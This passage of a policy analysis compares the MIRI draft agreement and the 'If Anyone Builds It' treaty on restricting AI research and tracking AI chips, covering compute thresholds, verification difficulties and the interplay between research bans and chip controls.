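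The MIRI agreement restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute needed for them. It also restricts work on training across scattered groups of chips, manufacturing AI chips and designing more efficient ones. A research division would classify these activities as prohibited or controlled, and controlled work could continue under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

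The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty has a broader scope. It restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of the most advanced models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

The MIRI agreement adds a list of approved network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors must check the training code before the run begins. If the list works, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce much the same kind of model in the treaty's tenth year as in its first. This is the only one of the remedies that deals with the cause of the drift rather than its effects.

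The list does not cover training runs below 10²² FLOP. These runs need no approval, so inspectors would not see the small experiments in which researchers can compare data or training algorithms. The general restrictions on research would still apply, but enforcing them would depend on somebody discovering the experiments.

Timing matters because some developments that would weaken governments' control over AI are almost impossible to reverse. Barnett examines fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Smuggled or hidden chips are difficult to recover, but a determined government can search for and seize them. He rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress. The others are new kinds of AI or greater gains from longer running time, and the development or release of certain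 dangerous models.

Once a method is published, thousands of computers hold copies and its users know it, so inspectors cannot take it back. A research ban can therefore preserve only the margin that exists when the ban begins. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Objections to a research ban

Inspectors would find a research ban much harder to verify than a limit on training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but someone can improve an algorithm with a notebook and a few small experiments. The MIRI agreement relies on inspectors to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend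 the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

Watching a few hundred researchers is feasible, and people might notice if they suddenly disappeared into a secret programme. But Barnett points out that researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may be unwilling to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. A state with no such programme would have trouble proving it. MIRI concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

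Precedents for restricting research and software are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and in 1975 biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. The United States classed encryption software as a military item until 1996, but by then people around the world were using strong encryption. Algorithms for training AI resemble encryption more than plutonium production, because anyone with a computer can copy and test them. MIRI itself says that precedents show a measure is feasible, but not that it works.

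The lost benefits are harder to estimate. A method that halves the cost of training a general-purpose model may also halve the cost of training one that designs medicines. Officials also cannot always tell where a discovery will lead. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like the kind of specific application that the MIRI agreement would encourage. The research division could have restricted Transformers once their wider use became clear, but by then the paper would have been public.

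AI systems that do research are a more serious problem for the ban. Interviews and job records reveal what people are doing, and legal penalties deter them. If models can design and run experiments, a secret programme needs fewer people. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

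The MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is much weaker now that leading companies use models for a growing share of their own research. The largest cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could run one of the top open models, whose weights Barnett puts at around 1,000 gigabytes. The same cluster could instead complete about 50 training runs of 10²² FLOP in a year.

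### Counting chips

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and in this respect they are closer to uranium than models are. The MIRI agreement requires each state to register every chip cluster above the size limit within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. States must announce transfers 14 days in advance, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Most of these rules are similar to those used in nuclear inspections.

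New chips are also easier to trace than new ideas. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Barnett considers new chips from these factories much easier to track than those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. Governments that expect a treaty might also secretly stockpile chips before it takes effect.

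The agreement measures clusters in H100-equivalents so it doesn't need a new limit whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip. A server with eight of the newer B200s exceeds the limit of 16 H100s. This unit accounts for better hardware but not for better training methods. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold a year, then after one year a cluster a third as large can train that model in the same time. To keep giving the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three.

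MIRI suggests that the limit might have to drop to 8 chips, but if the limit has to fall threefold each year, that drop would gain less than eight months. A limit below one chip would bring inspectors into private homes and small offices. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers and considers it morally undesirable to try.

Owners could also split a large training run among many small clusters, much as buyers in the 1990s could link computers that were each below the export limit. To address this, the MIRI agreement treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work together or have a fast enough connection. Its limit on memory serves the same purpose. Companies and independent groups are still publishing ways to train models over slower connections. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic this produces, though a skilled adversary might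 disguise it.

Research restrictions and chip controls therefore depend on each other. Unrestricted research soon makes the number of chips that matters too small to police, and people who ignore the research ban can use uncontrolled chips to test their ideas on a large scale and train a model with what they discover.
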